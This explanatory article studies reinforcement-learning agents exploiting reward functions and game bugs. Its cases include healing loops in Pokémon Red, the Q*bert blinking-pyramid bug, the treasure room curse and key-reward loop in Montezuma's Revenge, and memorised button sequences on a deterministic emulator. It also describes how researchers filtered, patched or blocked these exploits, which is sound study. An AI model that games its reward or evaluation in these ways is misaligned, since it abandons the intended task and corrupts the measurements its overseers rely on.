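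Whidden later worked with Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), on *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents earned 2 points for each event, such as beating a trainer or advancing the story, and 0.005 for each new location. They also earned points for gaining levels and for healing. Each time the agent's Pokémon regained health, it received

healing reward = 2.5 × the sum, over its Pokémon, of (health regained ÷ maximum health)

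Restoring one Pokémon from almost no health to full health was therefore worth more than an event and as much as 500 new locations. The researchers meant this to encourage sensible care between battles, but they deducted nothing for lost health, so an agent could gain reward by being hurt and healed repeatedly.

Agents that started with a Pokémon called Bulbasaur collected rewards for healing by prolonging battles with wild Zubats, bat-like creatures in a cave called Mt. Moon. Bulbasaur and Zubats can both restore their own health by draining their opponent's, so the battles went on almost endlessly. Shortly before Bulbasaur would have fainted, the agent went to a healing centre and collected the reward there too. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 23 for skilled human players. None of them reached Cerulean City, the next town, but 85% of the agents that started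 with Squirtle, another Pokémon, did. In other versions of the experiment, some agents stayed near the start and had the player's mother heal their Pokémon.

The published averages allow a rough check on whether the loop increased the agents' total reward. Compared with Bulbasaur agents trained without the healing reward, the looping agents completed about six fewer events and visited about 2,500 fewer locations, which lost them roughly 25 points. They also healed about 390 more times. Leaving aside discounting, level rewards and the few heals in the other group, the loop increased total reward if the average heal earned more than about 0.06 points, the reward for restoring less than 3% of one Pokémon's full health. The training reward itself was therefore probably at fault.

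Removing the healing reward allowed 26% of the Bulbasaur agents to reach Cerulean City, but agents also stopped visiting healing centres. Players restart at these centres after all their Pokémon have fainted, so agents that hadn't visited one had to walk back from the beginning each time. The share of Squirtle agents that beat the second gym leader fell from 27% to 7%.

Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found in *PokeRL* that agents paced back and forth between two tiles to collect a small reward for movement. Their final reward still gives 0.2 points for each unit of distance, but it adds at least 1 point for reaching a new tile, so pacing earns less than exploring as long as there is new ground nearby. They also added penalties for visiting a tile more than three times, repeating patterns of button presses and returning to the same small area. These penalties had to be mild, between 0.02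 and 0.2 points, because larger ones made training collapse.

Heavy looping fell from 41.2% of the 1,000 episodes before the change to 4.7% of the 1,000 after it. The researchers counted an episode as looping if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or set off the pattern detector more than twenty times. The penalties target those same behaviours, so the drop shows that agents responded to the penalties, but not that they got further in the game. After training, agents left the first house in about 65% of episodes and won their first battle about half the time, but Mudireddy and Patibandla give no matching figures for agents trained without the penalties.

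## What is the Q*bert bug, and was it in the game or the emulator?

In February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues described an agent that collected close to a million points on a Q*bert level it had already finished. It learned only from the game's score, whereas the Pokémon agents exploited rewards that researchers had written. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game awarded the points. Atari players suspected the emulator until one reported getting the same result on a real console.

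In _Q*bert_, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of the cubes they land on. The round ends when every cube has the right colour. Coily, a snake, chases the player, who can escape on discs beside the pyramid. Pixelated Arcade's _Q*bert_ reference page lists 25 points for a cube that reaches its final colour, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and a bonus for finishing the round.

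### The experiment

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their simple evolution strategy with the specialised one that Salimans and colleagues had used at OpenAI. OpenAI had not released its Atari code, so Chrabaszcz's team wrote their own version with Salimans's help. They trained each method three times on each of eight games of varying difficulty: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

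Every run used 400 processors for 10 hours. One processor tested the current network, and the other 399 each tested two noisy copies of it per generation, for a total of 798 copies. A run of 1,000 generations would therefore play about 800,000 episodes, and the researchers report that runs could last thousands of generations.

The network always chose the action with the highest output, so its play had no randomness. To vary the games, the researchers started each episode with up to 30 idle actions. They capped episodes at 25,000 steps, about 28 minutes of play at four frames a step. After training, they tested each final network on 30 episodes. They also tested a network saved after two hours or a billion frames, whichever came first.

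### A finished level that does not end

After the agent completes the first level, the second should begin, but the first pyramid stays on the screen and its cubes blink. The agent hops from cube to cube, apparently at random, while the score rises rapidly. According to a user in a thread that LS650 (2018) started on AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts, the agent in the published video had first quickly lost three lives by jumping off the bottom row. It completed the level on its last life, and no enemies threatened it on the blinking pyramid.

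To reach a million points in 28 minutes, the agent has to earn almost 600 points a second. Getting rid of Coily, the snake, earns 500 points, so an agent playing normally would have to do it more than once a second.

### Eight high scores out of thirty

The final network from this run averaged 263,242 points in its 30 tests, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) of 433,050. Scores can't fall below zero in this game, so a standard deviation that much larger than the average means that a few very high scores account for most of the total. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that 22 of the 30 tests gave a low score. As a simplification, suppose that those 22 all scored L and the other eight all scored H. Then

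average = (8H + 22L) / 30

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(8 × 22) / 30

The published figures give an H of about 981,000 and an L of about 2,100. A slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which many statistics programs use, gives 969,000 and 6,500. With either formula, eight scores just under a million are enough to produce both published numbers. Other counts fit less well, since seven successes would require an H above a million and nine would require a negative L.

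The network did not score close to its average of 263,242 in any single game. In most tests it scored a few thousand points, well below the 16,673 that the second-best run scored almost every time. One more success in the 30 tests would have raised the average by about 33,000, roughly twice the second-best run's score.

The other two runs did not find the bug, and neither did any of the three runs with the reimplemented OpenAI method. The best of those three scored exactly 12,775 in all 30 tests. The bug also took time to find. The networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved early in their own three runs scored at most 8,000 points.

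### Suspicion of the emulator

In the BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_, Warren Davis, who programmed the arcade original, said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". He didn't expect the arcade version to do the same, but he didn't know the code of the Atari port, which Pixelated Arcade credits to Dave Hampton. The researchers used one of the standard Atari games in OpenAI Gym, a research toolkit, but the BBC reported that they had used "an updated version of the game", which puzzled some Atari players.

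Many players blamed the emulator because they had played the cartridge for years and had never seen anything like the bug. In another AtariAge thread, started by mckafka99 (2018), one user tried to move after completing a level but couldn't, and wondered whether the emulator had a bug. Another pointed out that the ALE contained an old version of Stella, probably from the 3.x series. Commenters on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) had similar suspicions, and one asserted that the bug existed only in a bad port.

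A few players remembered it, however. One recalled seeing the blinking mode once on a real console, without knowing what had triggered it. Another, FujiSkunk, had seen it often enough to be sure it was a bug in the game. It happened when FujiSkunk moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, always with Coily on the board. FujiSkunk usually died before getting any benefit. These are old memories prompted by a video, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they count against the BBC's statement that no human player was believed to have found the trick.

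### The same trick on a real console

On 28 March 2018, the user gsampson35 wrote in mckafka99's thread that someone had found the trick, and a few days later pointed to a video of it on a console. The instructions were to follow the agent's pattern, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then move. The player can reach only the bottom two rows.

The Atari Compendium, a reference site that lists bugs and tricks in Atari games, has a fuller account. It credits the three researchers along with Scott Stilphen and Glen Sampson, who is presumably gsampson35. Copying the agent's moves exactly does not work, either on a real cartridge or in Stella. A red Coily appears, the pyramid stops blinking and the next round begins as usual. But if the player pauses slightly before the first jump, the pyramid keeps blinking and the score keeps rising.

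Stilphen and Sampson also found that a player can get past the bottom two rows by jumping while the cube underneath is blue. A player who reaches the top encounters a black Coily and garbled graphics, and the round resets. Jumping on the remaining disc at the lower left brings the game back to normal.

Because the trick works on a real console, the bug must be in the program on the cartridge. The Stella emulator and the console also behaved alike when players copied the moves exactly. The evidence comes from hobbyists' videos and descriptions, not a controlled experiment, but the instructions are specific enough for anyone with a cartridge to check.

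It is less clear why the agent didn't seem to need the pause. It may have paused too briefly for viewers to notice, and a person copying a video can't match its timing to a sixtieth of a second. The old version of Stella inside the ALE may also have had slightly different timing. Either could affect how easily the bug appears, but the bug would still be in the game.

The Compendium also describes the researchers' other discovery in this game, the life-for-points cycle, differently. It lists the jump with Coily close behind as a bug in which the player doesn't lose a life.

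### A theory from the game's memory

In July 2020, a user called ChildOfCv posted a possible explanation in LS650's thread. After a completed round, the program runs a bonus countdown and ends the round when it reaches zero. The countdown is stored at hexadecimal address $D0. A list of horizontal positions for the objects that come down the pyramid, with one entry per row, is stored just before it in memory. If an object somehow got one row below the bottom, the program would write its position over the countdown.

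A quirk in Coily's movement could put it there. Between jumps, the program counts down through 14 states. At state 7 it picks Coily's next square, and at state 0 it moves Coily there. When a round ends, the program sets the count to 32, and Coily stays still until the count is back in the normal range. If the count had already passed 7 when the round ended, it passes 7 again, so the program picks a square twice and Coily moves two squares instead of one.

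ChildOfCv suggests that the agent's game went as follows:

1. The agent completes the level from the bottom row, with Coily in the row just above.
2. The program has already picked a square for Coily in the bottom row, row 6, when the end of the level resets the count.
3. It picks again and sends Coily one row further down, to a row 7 that doesn't exist.
4. It keeps writing Coily's horizontal position to the entry for row 7, which is really the countdown.
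5. The countdown never reaches zero, so the level never ends.

Presumably the program also keeps awarding the bonus, which would explain the points. The theory also accounts for the lack of enemies, because Coily is off the bottom of the screen, unable to choose a direction. It fits FujiSkunk's recollection, from two years earlier, that Coily had to be on the board, and the Compendium's report that the blinking pyramid ends when a Coily appears. It doesn't explain how Coily gets back or why the pause matters.

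ChildOfCv had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that shows the contents of memory, so they called this "just a theory" and asked for a saved state from an affected game. Nobody appears to have published a confirmation since. Checking would not be difficult, because the ALE can return all 128 bytes of memory at every step, as the Farama Foundation's page for the game shows. Somebody could trigger the bug and see whether the byte at $D0 keeps going back up instead of running down to zero.

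### Did other agents find it?

At least one researcher knew about exploitable bugs in the game before the 2018 experiment became public. In December 2017, Machado and colleagues gave Q*bert as an example of a game where an agent can exploit bugs through "a perfectly timed sequence of actions". A footnote credits this to a personal communication from Ziyu Wang but gives no details, so it is unclear whether the blinking pyramid was one of these bugs.

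Machado and colleagues mentioned the bugs as a reason not to rely on random starts alone. If only the start of a game varies, the rest is deterministic and a precise sequence of moves can still work. Chrabaszcz and colleagues varied only the start of their games, using idle actions. These seem to have stopped the trick from working in 22 tests, but it still worked in the other eight.

Published scores contain another clue. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, October 2017) introduced QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the whole spread of possible returns, not just the average. The two variants tested differ only in the formula for measuring prediction errors. On Q*bert, QR-DQN-0 scored 26,646 and QR-DQN-1 scored 572,510. The paper does not discuss the difference. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*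 (2018) repeats the higher figure next to a score of only 25,750 for its own agent, IQN.

Some later agents have also scored far above the usual range. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports results for Agent57, an earlier agent that trained for a very long time, and MEME, a faster-learning agent that the paper introduces.

| Agent | Average score | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 13,117 | not given | Dabney and colleagues |
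| QR-DQN-0 | 26,646 | not given | Dabney and colleagues |
| QR-DQN-1 | 572,510 | not given | Dabney and colleagues |
| IQN | 25,750 | not given | *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* |
| Evolution strategy, best run | 263,242 | 433,050 | Chrabaszcz and colleagues |
| Agent57, 1 billion frames | 3,807 | 1,654 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
| Agent57, 90 billion frames | 437,607 | 111,088 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
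| MEME, 200 million frames | 96,190 | 17,377 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
| MEME, 1 billion frames | 238,454 | 272,387 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |

QR-DQN-1's average score of 572,510 is hard to explain without a bug of some kind, since two closely related agents scored about 26,000. If the blinking pyramid earns 975,000 points when it works and the agent otherwise scores 25,000, it would have to work in about 58% of games to produce that average. Repeatedly luring Coily, the snake, off the pyramid is a less likely source. At 500 points each time, the agent would have to do it about 1,145 times per game, or once every second and a half in an episode as long as those in the 2018 experiment. The blinking pyramid is a good candidate, but this is only an inference from the scores.

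The case is weaker for the later agents. Agent57 needed 90 billion frames, or about 48 years of play, to reach its high score, and an agent with that much practice might be able to complete many rounds. The spread of MEME's scores after a billion frames is larger than their average, as in the 2018 run, but the same is true of its scores in Bank Heist (average 87,793, spread 104,612), so a wide spread is not a reliable sign of this bug. After 200 million frames, MEME was already averaging 96,190 with little variation, which looks more like ordinary good play. To settle the question, someone would have to watch recordings of these agents or check whether they were still advancing from round to round.

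### Why the evolution strategy found it

Ranking agents by their total score over a whole episode helped the agent in the video find the bug, because it throws away three lives before reaching it. If the researchers had ended each training episode at the first lost life, the episode would have stopped before the agent completed the level.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also left rewards unclipped, and they think this drew their agents towards actions with large rewards in Space Invaders and Alien. The lack of clipping probably mattered less for the Q*bert bug. If the blinking pyramid gives points every few steps, the total would be high even with each reward clipped to 1, because ordinary play earns points much less often.

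If QR-DQN-1 did find the same bug, none of these conditions was necessary. Dabney and colleagues followed DQN's 2015 training procedure, which clipped rewards, discounted future ones and ended each episode when the agent lost a life. Exploiting the bug doesn't require much foresight, because the points begin to arrive soon after the first level ends. The hard part is finishing the level with everything in the right position and then moving at the right moment.

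The evolution strategy had a great many chances to find the bug. Each of its 798 copies played in a slightly different way for a whole episode, so they would have completed the level in different places and at different times. Even so, only one of the six runs in the main comparison found the bug, so luck played a large part.

The selection process may also explain why the final network was so unreliable. If the copies triggered the bug as often as the final network did, in about 27% of episodes, roughly 213 of the 798 would score near a million in each generation. Even if the added noise cut their success rate to a quarter of that, about 53 would still succeed, enough to fill all 50 places that count towards the next network. A copy that could trigger the bug from any start would be more likely to get one of those places, but because each copy played only one episode, it would rank no higher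 than a copy that happened to get a favourable start. The order among the successful copies would depend on smaller things, such as how soon they reached the blinking pyramid.

Their results in Breakout varied similarly. The best run averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158. Testing each copy on several episodes per generation would have favoured more reliable networks but left time for fewer generations.

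## Which bugs did agents find in Montezuma's Revenge, and what did the researchers do?

Bugs and other surprises turned up in Montezuma's Revenge because researchers kept trying stronger search methods on it, whereas the Q*bert bug was found by luck in one ordinary training run. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of ladders, ropes and enemies, collects keys that open doors, and reaches a treasure room that leads to the next level. Rewards are rare, and each one takes a long, exact sequence of moves.

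To get the first key, the player climbs down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jumps over a rolling skull and climbs a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps, or roughly nine hours of play at 15 decisions a second. The chances multiply, so if each of the five parts had a hypothetical 1 in 10 chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be 1 in 100,000. Standard reinforcement learning methods scored 2,500 points or less, even after 22 billion frames, or about 12 years of play.

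Most of the methods in this section avoid the problem by saving the emulator's state partway through a game and restarting from there. This also makes them good at finding bugs, because a rare sequence of moves only has to work once before the search can build on it.

### A key that reappears

Salimans and Chen used a single recording of human play. They made it with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes, and it scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. They then trained an agent backwards through the recording:

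1. Start the agent near the end of the recording, where it needs only a few correct moves to match the recorded score.
2. Train it by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its score from there.
3. Once at least 20% of its attempts do as well as the recording, move the starting point slightly earlier.
4. Continue until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

In a toy problem with two possible moves at each step, one of them fatal, random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to find a sequence of N correct moves, while backward training needs on the order of N². For 20 moves, that is about a million steps compared with 400.

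After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500. It mostly followed the recorded route but picked up more diamonds. It also waited long enough for a key to reappear, which let it continue differently from the recording. The recording contained no example of this to copy, but the agent learned only from the score, so it could depart from the recording wherever doing so raised its score.

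Salimans and Chen call the returning key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", though someone watching the agent play could easily mistake it for an emulator fault. They describe themselves as novice players, so it probably surprised them because they didn't know the game well.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) give better evidence in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. They explain that the key in the first room returns after a long enough delay, and that certain levels require the player to use it several times. If a level can't be finished without the returning key, the designers almost certainly meant it to return.

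An emulator fault would have cast doubt on the score, but the key is part of the game, so the score is valid. Mhammedi and Cohan accepted the same behaviour in their own agents. Some of their best agents move back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. The agents use the keys to finish levels sooner, though the behaviour looks like a score loop.

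### Go-Explore and the treasure room curse

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) tackled the game without a human recording. Many earlier agents had received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The researchers thought these agents failed for two reasons. An agent could use up the bonus on the way to a promising place, leave, and then have no incentive to return. Even if it tried to return, its random exploratory actions could knock it off course.

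Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of places and returning to them directly. To decide what counts as a new place, it shrinks the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. All screens that produce the same small image belong to one "cell". The search then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that the search has visited less often.
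2. Go back to it by restoring the saved state of the emulator.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the route and the score.
5. If a route reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old route.

This first stage uses no neural network and produces only fixed sequences of actions, which work because the emulator is deterministic. People disagree about whether researchers should be allowed to train this way. In a second stage, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a network that can cope with variation. They used Salimans and Chen's backward method, but replaced the human recording with the best routes and added randomness to the game.

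The researchers ran the first stage 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each, and 57 runs completed the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". Gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing in the treasure room, the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player on after a while. But after a particular sequence of actions, the player can stay indefinitely and keep collecting gems.

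For the curse bug, Ecoffet and colleagues cite a list on the Atari Compendium, the reference site that also documents the Q*bert trick. Players had therefore found the bug before Go-Explore did, and the most likely cause is an error in the game program.

Go-Explore's archive makes this kind of bug hard to avoid. The Q*bert network had to trigger its bug again in every game, but Go-Explore has to trigger the curse only once. It can then restore a saved state from inside the treasure room, collect another gem and store the result as a better route to the same cell. A route that doesn't use the bug stops earning points when the level ends, so it ends up with a lower score.

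Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before the second stage to keep them from inflating the results. They discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the highest in the archive. The curse prevents the player from leaving the treasure room, so a route that reached level 2 can't have triggered it on level 1. The rule could miss a route that triggered the curse at the end of the highest level reached, but this was probably rare, since only one of the 100 runs completed level 2.

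The first stage averaged 57,439 points, and the networks trained on the remaining routes averaged 43,763. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the filter only as a step in choosing routes for training, so the first-stage average probably includes routes that used the curse, while the networks' average does not.

They also tested a version of Go-Explore that knew the agent's position, room, level and keys. To help the search progress, it preferred cells on the highest level reached so far and cut a cell's weight to a tenth for each level further back. This also made it much less likely to exploit the bug, because it spent little time in old treasure rooms. None of its highest-scoring routes used the curse, so they needed no filter.

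### Sacrificed lives and a level that won't end

The same team's later paper, *First return, then explore*, describes a version of Go-Explore that returns to a chosen cell by playing instead of restoring a saved state. A neural network learns to do this, with extra rewards for reaching the cells along the way. This was the version that learned to give up lives as a shortcut.

When the character loses a life in Montezuma's Revenge, it reappears where it entered the room. This may help an agent that has to walk. If the agent has fetched a key from the far side of a room and needs to leave the way it came, dying saves it the walk back. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues called losing a life "a strict waste of time" because the character only returns to where it entered. Their claim is true for a search that can restore any saved state.

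The shortcut ran into a fault in the ALE's version of the game. If the agent finishes a level on its last life, the game doesn't let it move on to the next level. The researchers say this doesn't happen in the original game, though they don't identify which part of the software causes it. Their agent often reached the treasure room on its last life and could go no further.

Unlike the treasure room curse, this fault lowers the agent's score. Training didn't teach the agent to save a life because dying saved time immediately, while the discount factor of 0.99 gave almost no weight to points many hundreds of steps away on the next level.

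For this version only, the researchers ended each episode at the first death. The agent therefore never reached the treasure room on what the ALE counts as its last life, because its spare lives were still unused. The researchers argue that this avoids the bug without making the game easier. That seems right, since the agent gave up both its spare lives and a useful shortcut. It averaged 97,728 points on a single life, and might have scored more with all its lives in a corrected ALE.

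The team did fix another bug in the same software, one that made the score's rollover at one million points count as a huge negative reward. They don't explain why they fixed this bug but worked around the other.

### A bug in the middle room

Mhammedi and Cohan's 2026 method, Go-With-Uncertainty, also restarts from saved states, but it has no archive of cells. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. For each copy, the search chooses a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps. If a copy loses a life, the search replaces it with a clone of the group's "winner", the surviving copy with the highest score.

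Rewards are so rare that copies often have the same score, in which case the search gives priority to the one on the least familiar screen. It measures familiarity by training a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The first network's predictions are usually worse on screens it has seen less often.

The search occasionally resets a whole group to its winner. It also resets any group whose best score is below the highest score overall. Discoveries and exploits can therefore spread quickly to all 128 copies.

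During this search, Mhammedi and Cohan found a bug that they describe as previously undocumented. It occurs in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. They show the sequence frame by frame:

1. Four frames before the reward, the agent is on the rope on the right-hand side of the room.
2. It jumps to the left and, over the next three frames, approaches the platform where the skull rolls.
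3. In the last frame, it touches the platform.
4. If it is carrying a key, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward.

On its own, the bug would give the agent one reward for each key. But the key in the first room reappears by design, so the agent can fetch it, return to the middle room and collect the reward again, without limit. Stopping the key from reappearing would end this loop, but would also make some levels impossible to finish.

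The loop would be especially harmful to this search, because the search chooses the winner by score first and unfamiliarity second. A copy that kept using the bug would eventually outscore every copy that explored without it, and the search would then replace those copies with clones of the one using the bug. Mhammedi and Cohan report that the loop traps the agent on the same level.

The researchers treat the bug as part of the game. They don't report trying it on a real console, though players did try the Q*bert bug on one. The instructions are exact enough for a player to attempt it.

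To stop the search from using the bug, they added a check that runs whenever a copy receives a positive reward. It first establishes whether the agent is in the middle room. The program cuts a square of 20 by 20 pixels from the screen and compares it with stored squares from the same room on different levels:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between matching pixels)

If the distance is small enough, the program checks the area around the rope in the last four frames. A large change between consecutive frames suggests that the agent has just jumped off the rope.

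If both tests are positive, the program marks the copy as dead, as if it had lost a life. The copy can no longer become the winner, and the search soon replaces it with a clone of a copy that didn't use the bug. The program doesn't need to subtract the false points, because the whole branch ends.

### Filtering, patching and blocking

The researchers dealt with these findings at different stages, which affects how one should read their scores.

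| Finding | Probable cause | Response | Consequence for the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reappearing key | Intended feature | None | The points count |
| Treasure room curse, in Go-Explore | Game program | Filter routes before training the network | The network learns from routes without the curse |
| Last-life fault | ALE | End the episode at the first death | The score comes from one life |
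| Score rollover | ALE's reading of the score | Patch the software | Scores can pass one million |
| Middle-room bug | Probably the game program | Block the branch during the search | The search can't build on the false points |

Filtering leaves the game unchanged and removes unwanted results afterwards. It is simple, but by then the search has already spent time on the exploit. In Go-Explore, the 51 runs whose best routes used the curse might have found better routes that didn't use it if they had spent that time elsewhere, so the filtered score may underestimate how well the method can perform.

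Patching removes the fault, so the agent can play on normally, but scores from the patched game may not be comparable with earlier ones. This was not a problem for the rollover patch, because no earlier agent had come close to a million points in this game. It could be a problem for a patch to the middle-room bug, because nobody knows whether earlier agents had benefited from that bug.

Blocking an exploit keeps the search from spending time on it, but someone must first discover the exploit and write a test that catches every case without cutting off legitimate branches. Mhammedi and Cohan describe the image check as part of the search only. The network they train afterwards learns from the game's original rewards, so it could in principle rediscover the middle-room bug and keep the points.

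The researchers did add a separate check for the treasure room curse when testing the finished networks. They discarded any game in which a network received 30 or more rewards of exactly 1,000 points in a row. A network could still collect up to 29 such rewards in a row without setting off the check.

Discarding a game also differs from removing its false points. Suppose a network plays ten games and scores 100,000 in eight of them. In the other two, it has 200,000 points when it triggers the curse and then reaches a million. The table shows three ways to report the result.

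| Treatment of the two games | Average score |
|---|---|
| Count them in full | 280,000 |
| Count only the points before the curse | 120,000 |
| Discard them | 100,000 |

Discarding the games understates how well the network plays without the curse, because a network can trigger it only after finishing a level. Mhammedi and Cohan report that their networks averaged 196,312 points over ten training runs, but not how many test games they discarded, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

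The filter and the image check also rely on domain knowledge, meaning information about the specific game. Go-Explore's filter requires information about which level a route has reached, and the image check requires pictures of one room. Yet both teams present their results as achieved without domain knowledge. That description is fair in that neither measure shows the agent where to go. But Mhammedi and Cohan's search would have been stuck on one level without the check, so it did need some help from people who understood the game.

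## Can a memorised sequence of button presses pass for skill?

In almost every Atari game, the determinism that Go-Explore relied on in Montezuma's Revenge lets an agent that happens on a good sequence of button presses repeat it for the same score without looking at the screen. Researchers call this open-loop play. On the original ALE, it could match or beat some of the learning methods of the time.

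### Why the original ALE repeats itself

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that many games instead used a routine that computes each number from the previous one, producing a sequence that looks random. The first number came from the ROM, so the sequence was always the same, but the game advanced one step through it every frame, even on the title screen. People take varying amounts of time to start playing, so each game began at a different point in the sequence. Other games used the player's own moves as a source of variation.

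A program that starts on the same frame and makes the same moves gets neither kind of variation. Resetting the emulator could otherwise leave different values in its timers and memory, but according to Machado and colleagues, the ALE contains code that prevents this and ensures that every reset produces the same starting state.

### Playing without seeing the screen

Hausknecht and colleagues wanted to know how much of their evolved agents' success came from memorising moves. As a control, they evolved some networks that received a grid of random numbers instead of the game's picture. The random number generator had a fixed seed, so the same noise appeared in the same order in every game. The noise contained no information about enemies or obstacles, but a network could use it as a clock. For example, it could learn to jump when it received the pattern that always came at frame 500.

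These networks scored far better than random play and about as well as Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement learning method that accounted for many of the published Atari results at the time.

The researchers compared methods by how many standard deviations each scored above or below the average for a game. NEAT, which evolves a network's connections as well as its weights, averaged 0.09 when its input was noise that contained no information about the game. HyperNEAT, a related method that can handle much larger networks, did worse with the actual pixels, averaging −0.46.

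Seeing the game did help when the information was easy to use. NEAT's average rose to 0.67 when the researchers gave it the positions of objects they had identified by hand. HyperNEAT also did better with pixels than with noise (−0.46 compared with −0.78), but the difference was not statistically significant. It is hard to tell from such an agent's score alone whether it was reacting to the game or repeating memorised moves.

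### The Brute

The Brute is an algorithm that Machado and several of his colleagues designed to exploit the ALE's determinism. It uses no neural network. It keeps a tree of everything that has happened in its games so far, in which each node stands for one history, meaning all the actions and screens since the start of a game. It works as follows:

1. At each decision, the program looks up the current history in the tree.
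2. If it has been there before, it usually takes the action with the highest recorded value. Occasionally it takes a random action instead.
3. If the history is new, all actions are tied, so it picks one at random.
4. When the game ends, the program goes back through it from the last action to the first and updates the value of each action.
5. It starts a new game and follows the best sequence it has found so far.

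The update in step 4 is

value of action = reward just received + highest value recorded at the next node

with untried actions set to minus infinity. The result is a lower bound on what the action can earn, because the program has already earned that much by taking it.

Suppose the program's best game so far earned 400 points. In a later game, a random action at step 500 takes it off its usual path, and it scores 450. From then on, it makes the same move at step 500. One try is enough if the game is deterministic. If the game had any randomness, the program would have to try the move many times to find out whether the higher score was luck.

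The program acts randomly less often at nodes it has visited more, so it mostly repeats a well-tested opening and experiments more later in the game. Machado and colleagues think this works because single actions have little effect in most Atari games, so a program gains more from pursuing a few promising paths than from exploring every detail.

In tests on five games, with 50 million frames of training and episodes capped at five minutes, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but less in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Freeway. Under a different protocol, which Bellemare and colleagues used in 2015, it reportedly outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

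In Freeway, the Brute averaged 1.1 points, while DQN averaged 32.2. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. Random moves rarely get it across, so the Brute had almost nothing to memorise. A good sequence exists, but the Brute's search didn't find it. Hausknecht and colleagues found that evolution quickly produced networks that only pressed up, and later generations learned to avoid the cars.

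*Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program for Frogger that copies the game's state at every frame and tries each of the five available actions. Its developers learned only afterwards that a similar method, the Brute, already existed. They estimate that a naive policy could score between 32 and 36 points on the default four lives by memorising moves.

Memorised play can also be one component of a learning agent. In 2017, researchers announced that a system called Hybrid Reward Architecture had scored a million points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with a human high score of 266,330. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan pointed out that the system saved its moves whenever it completed a level and replayed them when it came to that level again. Without these replays, it scored about 25,000.

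### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to separate agents that react to the game from agents that recite moves. At each time step, the environment may ignore the agent's new choice and repeat the previous action:

action carried out = the agent's new choice, with probability 1 − p
action carried out = the previous action again, with probability p

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends a 0.25 probability, on each frame, that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This changes nothing while the agent holds the joystick in one direction, because the old and new actions are the same. When the agent switches to a new action, the change may come late.

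For the new action to take effect after exactly k repeats, the environment has to repeat the old action k times, with probability p each time, and then carry out the new one, with probability 1 − p. Assuming the agent keeps choosing the new action, the chance of this is

P(k repeats) = p^k × (1 − p)

When p is 0.25, the new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, after one repeat about 19% of the time, and after two repeats about 5% of the time. The paper's printed formula, (1 − p)^k × p, mistakenly swaps p and 1 − p. It would give an immediate response only 25% of the time, which contradicts the paper's definition.

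The average delay is p/(1 − p), or a third of a frame (about six milliseconds). A person would hardly notice it, but it can ruin a sequence that depends on exact timing. If a trick needs 20 changes of action, each on exactly the right frame, the chance that all 20 are on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

If each change can be up to one frame late, the chance of success rises to 0.9375^20, or about 27%. If each can be up to two frames late, it is about 73%. Sticky actions therefore penalise reliance on exact timing more than memorisation, and a memorised sequence that tolerates enough delay could still succeed.

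An agent that watches the screen can also correct for a delay. In Q*bert, one jump too many can send the player off the pyramid. Under sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before the player lands near the edge, and the jump will probably not repeat. Machado and colleagues contrast this with a random delay on each action, which would continue the old action until the delay had passed, whatever the agent did.

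They then repeated their test with sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute, no randomness | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

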